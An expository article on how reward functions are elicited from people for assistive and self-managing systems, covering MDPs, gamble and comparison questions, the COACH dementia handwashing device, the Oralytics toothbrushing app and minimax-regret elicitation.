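# Eliciting reward functions from users of assistive and self-managing systems

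## Reward functions and the people they are learned from

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and each action according to how good it is for the person a machine serves. Engineers write reward functions for machines that make long runs of decisions under uncertainty, because a computer can use the numbers to work out which behaviour earns the most reward. The numbers have to come from people, and obtaining them is called elicitation. This can be done by asking questions, offering comparisons or observing what people do.

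COACH is an experimental device that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. It tracks their hands with a camera and decides whether to wait, play a spoken prompt or call a carer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) lists conflicting goals for it: the person should finish the task, do as many steps as possible without a carer, and not become frustrated, while the carer should have to step in as little as possible. Whether to prompt now or wait another ten seconds depends on how much frustration is acceptable for the sake of a finished wash, which the camera cannot measure.

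The same problem arises in data centres, where the preferences come from administrators and customers. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, 2004) describes a prototype at IBM in which several applications, each with its own customers, share a pool of servers, and a central program moves servers between them as demand changes. To do this, the program needs a measure of how much each application would gain from one more server, in a common unit such as money. An administrator or a customer contract specifies the value of a given response time, and software uses that to calculate the value of a server.

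### States, rewards and values

Both systems can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. The handwashing device's states include where the hands are and which steps the person has completed, while the data centre's include the current division of servers and the current demand. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action in the current state, and a reward r(s, a) scores action a in state s. A policy picks an action for every state.

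Reward concerns a single moment. The value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. For a policy π, the value V of a state s is

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P is the transition probability.

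A state can have a lower reward than another but a much higher value. Suppose, for illustration, that standing with soapy hands has a reward of −1, since it is uncomfortable and achieves nothing yet. Rinsing has a reward of 0, and having clean, dry hands has a reward of 10, after which the activity ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of soapy hands is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Walking away from the sink with dry, unwashed hands has a reward of 2 because it is comfortable, and its value is also 2 because nothing follows. If γ is 0.5 instead, the value of soapy hands drops to 1.5, and walking away becomes the better choice.

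Decision analysts and builders of self-managing systems speak more often of a utility function, a numerical scale of how much a person wants each outcome. The sum of the discounted rewards along a course of events serves as the utility of that course.

### Why rewards are hard to state

Engineers can estimate transition probabilities by observing what happens. Boger and colleagues refined some versions of their model with 21 hours of video, covering 600 trials in which carers helped patients. Rewards cannot be observed on video in this way, and they vary more between users than the workings of a sink do. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why people struggle to specify rewards as numbers.

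People can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer, but they find it extremely difficult to say by how much. Boger and colleagues found that carers often could not quantify the value of a partly finished task relative to a finished one, or the penalty for a prompt. When software answers on behalf of an application, the difficulty is computational rather than psychological. Boutilier, Das and colleagues (2003) point out in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* that finding the value of even one allocation of servers can take a combination of optimisation and simulation.

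The number of rewards is another difficulty. A toy version of the data centre, with two servers and three units of resource to divide, already has 90 states and 10 actions, which makes 900 state-action pairs. The handwashing model had about 25 million states and 20 actions. Nobody can specify that many rewards one by one, so in practice designers assume some structure that lets a few numbers determine many rewards.

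The last reason is that people mix up reward and value. A state can seem good because of what it leads to. A carer who calls soapy hands "good" is probably reporting a value, something like the 7.1 in the example above, when the machine needs the reward, −1. If 7.1 is entered as the reward, the machine receives it at every step that the hands stay soapy, and the model's best policy is to keep the person soaping forever.

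*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that people answer this way. The researchers taught online participants a delivery game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays a dollar or two for most moves. Participants then chose between pairs of short clips of the van driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. Among pairs with the same difference in earnings between the clips, people still leaned towards the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more by the end (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). Long-term value affected their answers even though they had just been taught the reward of every move.

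### Questions about gambles

The standard gamble is an old method in decision analysis for measuring strength of preference. The analyst assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then asks the respondent to choose between outcome x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies p until the respondent is indifferent between the two. The utility of x must then equal that of the lottery, which is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. In the health example of *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a person who is indifferent between staying ill and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full health and a 0.2 chance of death gives the illness a utility of 0.8.

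Naming an exact probability is hard. A bound query asks only whether a reward is at least a given number, b. It can also be posed as a gamble. Suppose the rewards in a task run from −10 to 30 and the question is whether a wash without soap deserves at least 10. Ten is halfway along the range, so the carer can answer by choosing between a wash without soap for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst outcome. Boutilier (2014), in the course notes *2534 Lecture 3*, calls such questions easier to answer but much less informative. If b is always the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and five answers reduce it to 1/32 of its original width.

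Asking respondents about gambles does not by itself keep them from confusing reward with value. To judge reward alone, they have to imagine that nothing later depends on the outcome, which is odd when the outcome is half-washed hands. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their own method does not solve this problem.

The arithmetic also assumes that people weigh lotteries by expected utility, and they often do not. Boutilier's notes describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of respondents chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. The standard gamble also gives different results from its main rival in health research, the time trade-off, which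 measures how many years of life a person would give up to be well. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, applied both methods to three states of health and got significantly different numbers. The differences disappeared once they corrected for the extra weight that people put on losses, for their distortion of probabilities and for the way they value added years of life. This is encouraging for the standard gamble, but the corrections need further measurements from each respondent, which an assistive device will seldom have the chance to make.

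### Questions about pairs

Comparisons ask for less. The respondent sees two options, A and B, and picks one. Since people slip, and since they slip more when the options are close, researchers usually model the choice as a matter of chance:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and b measures how careful the respondent is. At b = 0 the respondent chooses at random, and as b grows the chance of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches 1. The table gives this chance for a careful respondent and for a careless one.

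| Gap in reward | Careful (b = 3) | Careless (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 52% |
| 1 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 88% |

A learning program runs the formula backwards. It searches for the rewards under which the choices that people actually made were most probable.

The formula limits what such a search can find, because it depends only on the product of b and the gap. A careless person with strong preferences therefore looks exactly like a careful person with mild ones. This is harmless for most purposes, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward is a more serious problem, because it cancels out of any comparison between clips of equal length but can reverse the best policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a machine receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2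 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes never to reach the goal.

A respondent who never makes errors can reveal less about a reward function than one who does. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0 and a risky one has a reward of either W or −10, with equal probability. A perfectly consistent person who compares outcomes will rank W above 0 and 0 above −10 whether W is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if W is more than 10. A noisy respondent's errors provide the missing information because they become more common as the difference between two outcomes' rewards shrinks. Asking the person to choose between the safe and risky actions reveals directly whether the risk is worth taking.

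When A is a clip of behaviour, r(A) is usually the sum of the rewards within the clip, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Knox and colleagues propose using the clip's shortfall instead, which is the value of its first state minus the sum of the rewards earned and the value of its last state. If two clips of a van each have rewards that sum to −2, they are equal on the first measure even if the van drives towards its destination in one and away from it in the other. Their shortfalls differ, so the second measure suits respondents who judge a clip by where the behaviour is leading.

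### Testing without a true answer

All these methods assume a true reward function, which nobody can observe. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" in the research literature. A person's answer depends on the question as well as on what the person wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured the question's influence in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used the delivery game again, with the same rewards for everyone, and split people into three groups of about 40. One group saw the summed reward of each clip, another saw its shortfall, and the third saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the figures, but people's choices shifted significantly towards those favoured by the figure they saw. Training people to judge by one measure had a similar effect within the same game, as did rewording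 the question in some settings.

Economists disagree about whether such answers reflect fixed preferences. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (2022) distinguishes two interpretations of a corrected answer. The correction may reveal a true preference that bias had hidden, or it may only make responses more consistent when there was no true preference behind them. Designers don't need to settle this question, but they do need some other way to judge whether an elicited reward function is good, and researchers use four.

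The cheapest way to test a method is with a simulated user, a program that answers the method's questions according to a known reward function. Because the true reward function is known, researchers can calculate exactly how much reward a learned policy loses. The results depend heavily on how the program answers. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) includes simulated teachers that choose noisily, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip questions or answer wrongly at random, because an ideal teacher is unrealistic. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two learning methods did well on this kind of test only while the teacher made no errors, and became significantly worse as its choices grew noisier. Tests with simulated users can show that a method recovers a reward function from answers of an assumed kind, and how many questions it needs, but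 not that people answer that way.

Researchers can test a model on real respondents by holding back some answers and predicting them from the rest. Knox and colleagues did this for their 1,812 choices, using the rewards they had taught the respondents and fitting only the scale. The summed-reward model had an error of 0.62 and the shortfall model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for coin-tossing. The two models gave people's actual choices average probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent (geometric means), so the better model still left most of the variation unexplained. Prediction can show that a model captures regularities in people's answers, but prediction alone cannot distinguish a preference from a bias that everyone shares.

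In another test, people judge the policies that a reward function produces instead of its numbers. This suits respondents like the carers whom Boger and colleagues interviewed, who often "recognize a good policy when they see it" even when they cannot assign a number to a prompt. Such user studies, which are controlled and usually short, can show which of two behaviours people prefer, but not whether they would still prefer it after a month or whether a better policy was left out.

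Behaviour in daily use comes closest to showing whether an assistive device serves its purpose. In a field test, people live or work with the system in their ordinary surroundings, and researchers record whether they finish their tasks, override the machine or switch it off. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a step towards such a test, an efficacy study of COACH among the people it was meant to help. Daily use can show whether the whole system serves its users, but it cannot easily isolate the reward function, since a misread hand position or a badly worded prompt can disrupt handwashing as much as an incorrect reward value can.

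## Rewards set by designers and carers

Designers can avoid questioning users by writing the reward function themselves. They choose reward values, compute the best policy under them, watch how it behaves and adjust the values until the behaviour looks right. Anyone who sets rewards on a user's behalf, whether a designer, a clinician or a carer, is a proxy.

COACH, the handwashing device, has relied on proxies because Mihailidis and colleagues ruled out any design that needed button presses or other explicit feedback. They thought it unreasonable to expect such feedback from people with Alzheimer's disease or from overworked carers.

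### What COACH sees and what it can do

The device went through three versions. The first tracked a wristband and followed hand-written rules. The second replaced the rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), and the third also accounted for what the camera failed to show.

In the third version, a camera above the sink films the hands and the towel. The software tracks each one with a loose cluster of small colour patches (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009, *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia*). The patches move together but can spread out or bunch up, so the software keeps track of a hand that changes shape or is partly hidden by the towel. It then assigns each position to one of a few areas, such as the taps, the soap or the water.

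These positions do not show for certain what has happened. If the hands move from the taps to the sink, the person has probably turned the water on, but may have given up. The designers therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose current state the program has to estimate. The program keeps a probability for every possible state and updates them all as the hands move.

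Each state includes the stage of the task (whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is running) and what the person is doing. It also includes estimates of the person's level of dementia, whether they are aware of what they are doing, and which kind of prompt they respond to. A few bookkeeping variables bring the total to 207,360 states. The estimate of dementia carries over from one day to the next, while the estimate of responsiveness resets at each wash. Someone who stays still for a long time is probably unaware of the task.

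The prompts come in three strengths. For the taps, the mildest prompt uses the person's name, mentions that they are washing their hands and asks them to turn the water on. A stronger one suggests turning the silver knobs, and the strongest adds a video of the action, shot from the user's point of view. The review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* reports that video had worked better than sound alone in an earlier test with eight people with dementia.

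### The price of a prompt

Boger, Hoey and colleagues published the full reward function for the second version. The reward at any moment is the sum of a reward for the state and a penalty for the action.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing the wash | +300 |
| Reaching a step for the first time | +3 |
| Reaching the same step again | 0 |
| Minimal prompt ("Use the soap") | −3 |
| Moderate prompt ("Use the pink soap") | −5 |
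| Specific prompt, with the person's name | −7 |
| Calling the carer | −1,000 |

Rewarding each step only once prevents the program from increasing its total reward by guiding someone through the same step repeatedly. The designers penalized more detailed prompts more heavily because they wanted people to do as much as possible for themselves.

These numbers determine how much a prompt must raise the chance of success to justify the annoyance it causes. When the program has one last chance to prompt, a specific prompt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a finished wash by more than 7/300, or 2.3 percentage points, ignoring discounting and the small rewards for steps. If a person disliked such prompts enough to justify a penalty of 60, the prompt would have to raise the chance by 20 points. In practice the program usually starts with minimal prompts, since it can follow an ignored prompt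 with a stronger one.

The designers chose the penalty for calling the carer to suit their first evaluation. They wanted to compare the program's prompting with that of a human carer, who had nobody to call, so they set the penalty too high for the program ever to call. In normal use, they wrote, the penalty should be smaller than the reward for a finished wash, which is 300. Their model assumes that the carer always gets the hands washed, so a call with penalty c yields 300 − c. Carrying on without help yields roughly 300p, where p is the chance that the person will finish. The program should therefore call when p falls below 1 − c/300. With a penalty of 200, it waits until the chance of success is below one in three, and with a penalty of 50, it calls as soon as the chance drops below five in six. Raising the penalty therefore means the carer is called less often but the person struggles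 alone for longer.

In the third version, the penalty for calling the carer depended on the person. Hoey, von Bertoldi and colleagues, in *Assisting Persons with Dementia during Handwashing*, describe a large penalty when the user is aware or responsive. They also penalize prompts, because prompts can make users feel they have lost independence.

None of these numbers came from formal elicitation. For the second version, Boger and colleagues altered the rewards repeatedly until the program behaved well in simulated washes. They also drew on earlier trials and "brief interactions with caregivers".

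Two evaluations preceded the trial of the third version. In one, a simulated-user test, Hoey and colleagues compared policies on seven types of imaginary user. The POMDP policy earned an average reward of 6.0, against 3.9 for a set of hand-made rules, 1.0 for doing nothing and −95.3 for always calling the carer. With the most capable type of user, doing nothing earned 10.0 and the POMDP policy 9.8. The scores come from the designers' own reward function, so the test measures how well the planner optimizes that function, not whether the function is right.

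In the other evaluation, thirty professional carers served as outside judges of the second version's policy. They watched six videos of an actor washing his hands as if he had dementia. An experienced carer prompted him in all six, using her own judgement in three and reading out the program's prompts in the other three. The judges, who did not know that a computer was involved, rated the human strategy significantly higher on every measure, including timing and overall effectiveness. The program did as well or better in only 28 of 150 comparisons. Many of the judges' comments concerned wording and the order of steps, which a designer can change without changing the reward. Seventeen of the 30 also stressed that patients need enough time to complete a step, which is directly relevant to how heavily the reward should penalise early prompts.

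### Trials with people with dementia

In a trial of the first version with ten people, the number of steps done without a carer rose by about 25 per cent. In *The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues describe a much harder case, an 84-year-old woman who used the second version and had scored 1 out of 30 on a standard test of cognition. The researchers alternated periods with and without the device. In the three periods without it, she completed 0.8, 1.6 and 1.7 of six steps without a carer. In the two periods with it, she completed 2.1 and 2.8, and her carer had to intervene less often. Yet she responded positively to only 6 per cent of the device's 325 prompts.

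The trial of the third version lasted eight weeks and included six people in a care home in Toronto. Each washed their hands once every weekday, for ten days without COACH and then ten with it, and then repeated both periods. A carer hired for the study helped as usual in the periods without COACH. When COACH was in use, she watched from the hallway and came in if it called her or if she thought the person needed her.

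| Participant | Steps done without a carer, of 5 (without COACH → with) | Carer interactions per wash (without COACH → with) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |

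Mihailidis and colleagues report that, with the device, the five people with moderate dementia did 11 per cent more steps unaided and needed about 60 per cent fewer interactions with the carer. Two of the five hardly needed help to begin with, so the averages depend mostly on the 92-year-old woman and the man. Performance generally dropped when the researchers took the device away and recovered when they brought it back, which suggests that the device, rather than practice, caused the improvement. The researchers tested the device with its intended users, but in a specially fitted washroom, with everyone seated in a wheelchair and a carer close by, so using it at home would be a harder test.

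The trial also exposed a weakness in the reward function. The designers had based the penalty for a prompt only on its level of detail, but unneeded prompts do more harm than needed ones. COACH gave 147 needed prompts and 152 unneeded ones. The unneeded prompts sometimes irritated and confused people, who then became less likely to finish even if later prompts were correct. One woman would ask what she had done and then tell the device to "Shut up". When COACH failed to prompt someone who was stuck, the carer usually had to step in, but this tended to cause less frustration than an unneeded prompt.

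However, most of the needless prompts had little to do with rewards. Seventy per cent of them told people to use the soap, and over half of those came after the person had finished washing. The designers had programmed the device's estimate of progress to drift slowly back towards unwashed hands, so that it could recover from wrongly registering the task as complete. As a result, the device told people who dried their hands slowly to start again.

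### Carers as proxies

Relying on carers is most justified when the user cannot answer. A standard gamble would have been useless with the woman who scored 1 out of 30, and in the later trial substitute decision makers had to consent on the participants' behalf. Carers also notice things that engineers miss. Several of the 30 judges pointed out that turning off the tap is a cue to pick up the towel, and 12 wanted prompts tailored to each person's abilities.

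But carers have their own interests. Deciding when COACH should call for help can mean choosing between sparing the carer work and helping the user. A tired carer may want fewer calls than a frightened patient does, while a carer worried about accidents may want more. Carers and users may also differ over how long the device should wait before interrupting. Mihailidis and colleagues saw participants resume the task correctly after pauses that were perhaps longer than most carers would wait. A reward function fitted to carers' habits could have made the device interrupt those participants.

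Refusal is even harder for a proxy to interpret. The 89-year-old woman in the trial regularly left out the soap, and when COACH prompted her to use it she often replied, "No thank you, I don't want to". She did use it when a human carer asked. The decision model could not represent someone who understands a prompt and declines. In the model, a person who is aware of the task does the right thing, so a refusal counts as evidence of low awareness or responsiveness, and the device is likely to respond with a more detailed prompt or a call to the carer. Hygiene may be a good reason to overrule her, but the designers made that judgement when they defined a successful wash.

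Measuring a proxy's accuracy requires answers from the users who can still give them. The COACH trial instead measured agreement between two trained raters who scored the same videos. Their kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, was 0.96 for which steps people did alone but only 0.69 for how often the carer intervened, partly because a spoken cue followed by a gesture could count as one prompt or two. Annoyance at a prompt is harder to see than either of these, and the score sheets had no place for participants' own ratings of it.

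Agreement alone would not be enough to justify using a proxy's numbers. Suppose carers rank patients perfectly by how much they mind being prompted, but set every patient's penalty for prompting at a tenth of its true size. The device would still prompt everyone too much. For reward functions, a constant bias like this can matter more than random disagreement.

### A penalty for bothering people

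Designers often write the reward functions even for users who can speak for themselves, such as users of a toothbrushing app. Oralytics is a smartphone app that decides twice a day, an hour before each usual brushing time, whether to send an encouraging message. In *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe the reward function they planned for a trial with about 72 people over 70 days.

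They measure the quality of each brushing session as

Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. The cap keeps the program from encouraging people to brush for too long. The reward is R = Q − C, where C is a penalty for burdening the user. If the program sends no message, C is zero. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁ × [recent quality > 111 and recent messages > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [recent messages > 0.8].

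Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Recent quality and recent messages are averages over the past week that give more weight to the latest sessions. A message average of 0.5 means the user received a message on roughly half of the possible occasions. The designers planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

If someone who brushes well has recently received messages on 60 per cent of occasions, another message incurs a penalty of 100, so it is worthwhile only if it raises quality by more than 100. Quality cannot exceed 180, so that is possible only if the person would otherwise have scored below 80. The penalty therefore almost bans further messages to good brushers until their average message rate falls. Someone who brushes badly can receive many more messages before any penalty applies.

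Oralytics needs the penalty because it uses a contextual bandit, which estimates the immediate reward of each action in each situation and ignores the action's effect on later situations. The designers expected each person's data to be too sparse and noisy to learn a full MDP. Without the penalty, the bandit would keep sending messages as people grew tired of them. The penalty represents that future loss, so the designers deliberately included some long-term value in the reward, a mixture that causes problems when people make it unknowingly.

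Annoyance therefore has no weight of its own in Oralytics. Trella and colleagues judge the program by total brushing quality, without the penalty, and burden matters to them because burdened users stop responding. A user who brushed perfectly but hated every message would count as a complete success. COACH's designers, by contrast, treated the loss of independence as bad in itself.

To choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, Trella and colleagues built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people. None had received messages, so the researchers had to assume how well messages would work and how quickly people would tire of them. When a simulated user received too many messages, later messages had only 80 per cent, 50 per cent or none of their original effect. The user recovered after a week if the messages had eased off. The researchers simulated the planned trial 100 times for each combination of penalties.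 Using no penalty gave the worst results under every assumption, and the best penalties were larger when users tired more severely.

The test favours the penalty because its simulated users tire of messages at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty, 111 for quality and 0.5 or 0.8 for messages. The results show that a penalty helps if people tire in this way, but real people may have other thresholds or find a single badly timed message more annoying than a week of good ones.

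The tuning also raised a question of fairness. The researchers looked at average brushing quality and at the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of users fall below. A ξ₁ of zero was best for this lower group, while the average user did better with a positive ξ₁ if messages lost their effect quickly. The designers set both weights to 100 on the users' behalf, as a compromise between groups and between assumptions.

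Maximising a total can favour some users even more when help is scarce. Suppose a human coach has time for one call, which would add 40 seconds of brushing for a person who already manages 100 seconds, or 15 for a person who manages 30. Under a rule that maximises the total, the coach calls the person who already brushes longer. If poverty or illness makes some people respond less to a call, the same rule will repeatedly pass them over, even though the reward function counts everyone's seconds equally.

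### Goals that users set themselves

In health coaching it is normal to ask clients what they want to achieve. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, bring this practice into the reward function. Each user has a personal reward

r = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_K U_K,

where each U scores one goal or preference and the weights w add up to 1. One score might rise until the user reaches 8,000 steps a day, and another might fall with every notification. Users can change their goals and weights over time.

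When each user has a personal reward, a program that learns about each user separately learns slowly. Mandyam and colleagues designed a program that instead pools everyone's data to predict how an action will affect an outcome, such as the number of steps, then scores the prediction with the individual's own reward. At each decision, it draws one plausible set of predictions from its current estimates, picks the action that looks best for that user, observes the outcome and updates the estimates. They proved that the total shortfall from the best possible choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, as it does for the standard method with a single shared goal.

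They also asked 209 people in an online survey what would motivate them to exercise more. Financial incentives were the most popular and notifications the least, but individual ratings varied widely. They then built a simulation by combining these ratings with records from a study of gym attendance, matching people by characteristics such as age and gender. When the program used personal preferences, it chose actions that people liked considerably better, and the number of gym visits was about the same as when it aimed at visits alone or chose at random. The simulation could not show whether people respond better to an intervention they like, because the preferences and the gym visits came from different people.

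The designers still kept much of the control. They decided how much weight to give preferences relative to gym visits by asking people whether they would follow an AI system's advice, and gave more weight to the preferences of those who would not. This is a reasonable guess, but someone who distrusts AI may still care more about going to the gym than about how the reminders arrive. The method also needs numerical goals, and Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that a wish such as feeling healthier in one's body does not translate directly into a number of steps.

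## Choosing questions by the worst-case loss they remove

A carer who cannot say exactly how annoying a prompt is may still be sure that the value lies between two rough limits. Such limits can be enough to choose a good policy, since many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier used this observation in a method that starts with a lower and an upper limit for every reward. The program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, asks a question that should reduce this loss, and repeats. It can stop once the loss is acceptable, even if most rewards are still uncertain.

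### Regret

Let R be the set of reward functions that fit everything the user has said so far. Each answer removes some reward functions from R. The regret of a policy π under a reward function r is the value that π loses compared with the best policy for r:

Regret(π, r) = [max over π′ of V(π′, r)] − V(π, r),

where V(π, r) is the value of following π from the start when the rewards are r. The true r could be anything in R, so the program looks at the largest possible loss, which is the maximum regret of π:

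MaxRegret(π) = max over r in R of Regret(π, r).

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

MinimaxRegret = min over π of MaxRegret(π).

If the minimax regret is 2, the program has a policy that comes within 2 of the best possible value, whichever reward function in R is the true one.

Suppose a device must decide once whether to wait or prompt. Waiting is worth 4, and prompting is worth between 0 and 10. If the device always waits, it loses 6 when prompting is worth 10. If it always prompts, it loses 4 when prompting is worth nothing. It can reduce its worst-case loss by choosing at random.

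| Policy | Loss if prompting is worth 0 | Loss if prompting is worth 10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always prompt | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 60% of the time | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Prompting more often than 60 per cent of the time would increase the loss in the first case, and prompting less often would increase it in the second, so the minimax regret is 2.4.

Now suppose the device asks whether prompting is worth at least 5. If the carer says yes, prompting is certainly better than waiting, and always prompting has a maximum regret of 0. If the carer says no, prompting is worth between 0 and 5, and the best policy is to prompt 20 per cent of the time, with a maximum regret of 0.8. Asking whether prompting is worth at least 4 would be better, because either answer would show which action is best without the carer having to say more precisely how much prompting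 is worth.

Most earlier research on planning with uncertain models used a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the highest value in the worst case. In the example, prompting could be worth 0 and waiting is always worth 4, so the maximin policy is to wait, even though waiting could earn 6 less than prompting. Regret counts a low reward against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function.

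### Finding the policy

To calculate regret in a longer task, it helps to separate what a policy does from how good its actions are. The visit frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a device prompts once and then waits forever, the visit frequency of prompting is 1 and that of waiting is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The value of the policy is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its visit frequency:

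V = Σ f(s, a) r(s, a).

With the frequencies fixed, the value is a linear function of the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on this property.

The frequencies have to be consistent with how the world works. Visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there, α(s), plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

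Σ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over the actions a and the second over all pairs of a previous state s′ and action a′. Any non-negative frequencies that satisfy this equation correspond to a policy. To recover it, the program divides f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

A direct search for the policy with the smallest maximum regret would have to account for infinitely many reward functions. Regan and Boutilier avoid this by alternating between two smaller problems. The master problem uses a short list of bad cases, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy for it. Solving it gives the frequencies f that make the largest loss on the list as small as possible. The subproblem is to search all of R for the reward function under which f loses most. If that loss is larger than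 the one from the master problem, they add the new case to the list and solve the master problem again. When the two losses are equal, no worse case exists and the search ends.

In the example, the list starts empty, so the solution to the master problem can be any policy, such as always waiting. Solving the subproblem shows that this policy loses 6 if prompting is worth 10. With only that case on the list, the master problem's solution is to always prompt, but the subproblem gives a loss of 4 if prompting is worth 0. With both cases on the list, the master problem's solution is to prompt 60 per cent of the time, with a loss of 2.4. The subproblem gives no larger loss, so the search ends after three rounds.

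The master problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is much harder because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair to represent the adversary's policy. Planners who use maximin with uncertain transition probabilities can often solve the task one step at a time. Doing this for regret would give the adversary too much power, since prompting could then be worth 10 at one moment and 0 at the next. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising maximum regret is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

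Regan and Boutilier also tried a shortcut that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. On random problems its error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent. However, it can miss the worst case and underestimate the loss, so its figure is no longer a guarantee.

### Choosing the question

Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for deciding which reward to ask about. The first, "halve largest gap", picks the reward with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits. The second, "current solution", multiplies each gap by the visit frequency under the program's policy or the adversary's, whichever is higher, and picks the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects has no effect on the current regret, so the second rule does not pick it.

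Suppose the reward for calling a carer in some rare situation is uncertain by 100, but neither policy visits that situation with a frequency above 0.01. The reward for a prompt at the taps is uncertain by only 10, but has a visit frequency of 2. The first rule selects the question about the call, while the second selects the question about the prompt because it scores the prompt 20 and the call 1.

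Under both rules, the program then asks whether the reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, which is simple but can take more questions than necessary. If prompting in the earlier example is worth 4.5, the program asks about 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 before the answers establish that prompting beats waiting, although one question about 4 would have been enough.

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), had already shown how to choose the threshold as well, for single decisions with a fixed list of options. As the threshold rises, the regret left after a "yes" never rises and the regret left after a "no" never falls. The threshold with the lowest worst-case regret is therefore where the two meet, which is 4 in the example.

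Judging questions only by their worse answer works poorly because often every available question has one answer that leaves the regret unchanged, so none appears worth asking. In a simulated bidding task with 27 options, this rule always stalled within five questions, when the guaranteed limit on the loss still averaged 0.8 on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. When Wang and Boutilier instead weighted each answer by its probability, assuming that the true utility was equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, the average limit fell below 0.1 within 20 questions. If that assumption is wrong, the program may ask more questions than necessary, but the limit still holds because it does not depend on the probabilities.

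### Tests with simulated answers

The 2009 experiments were simulated-user tests. A program that held the true rewards answered every question without error.

The first experiment used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier tried both query rules with both criteria, minimax regret and maximin. Minimax regret with the current-solution rule did best. On average it reached zero regret, and so proved its policy optimal, in under 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. It had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served mainly to prove optimality.

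Most of the rewards were still very uncertain at the end, when the total width of their intervals was 67.8 per cent of the original. Halving the largest gap shrank the intervals to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly, since it led to many questions about rewards that hardly affected the choice of policy. Under the current-solution rule, the program asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. After the early stages, the resulting policies even had better worst-case values than the maximin policies, because the questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

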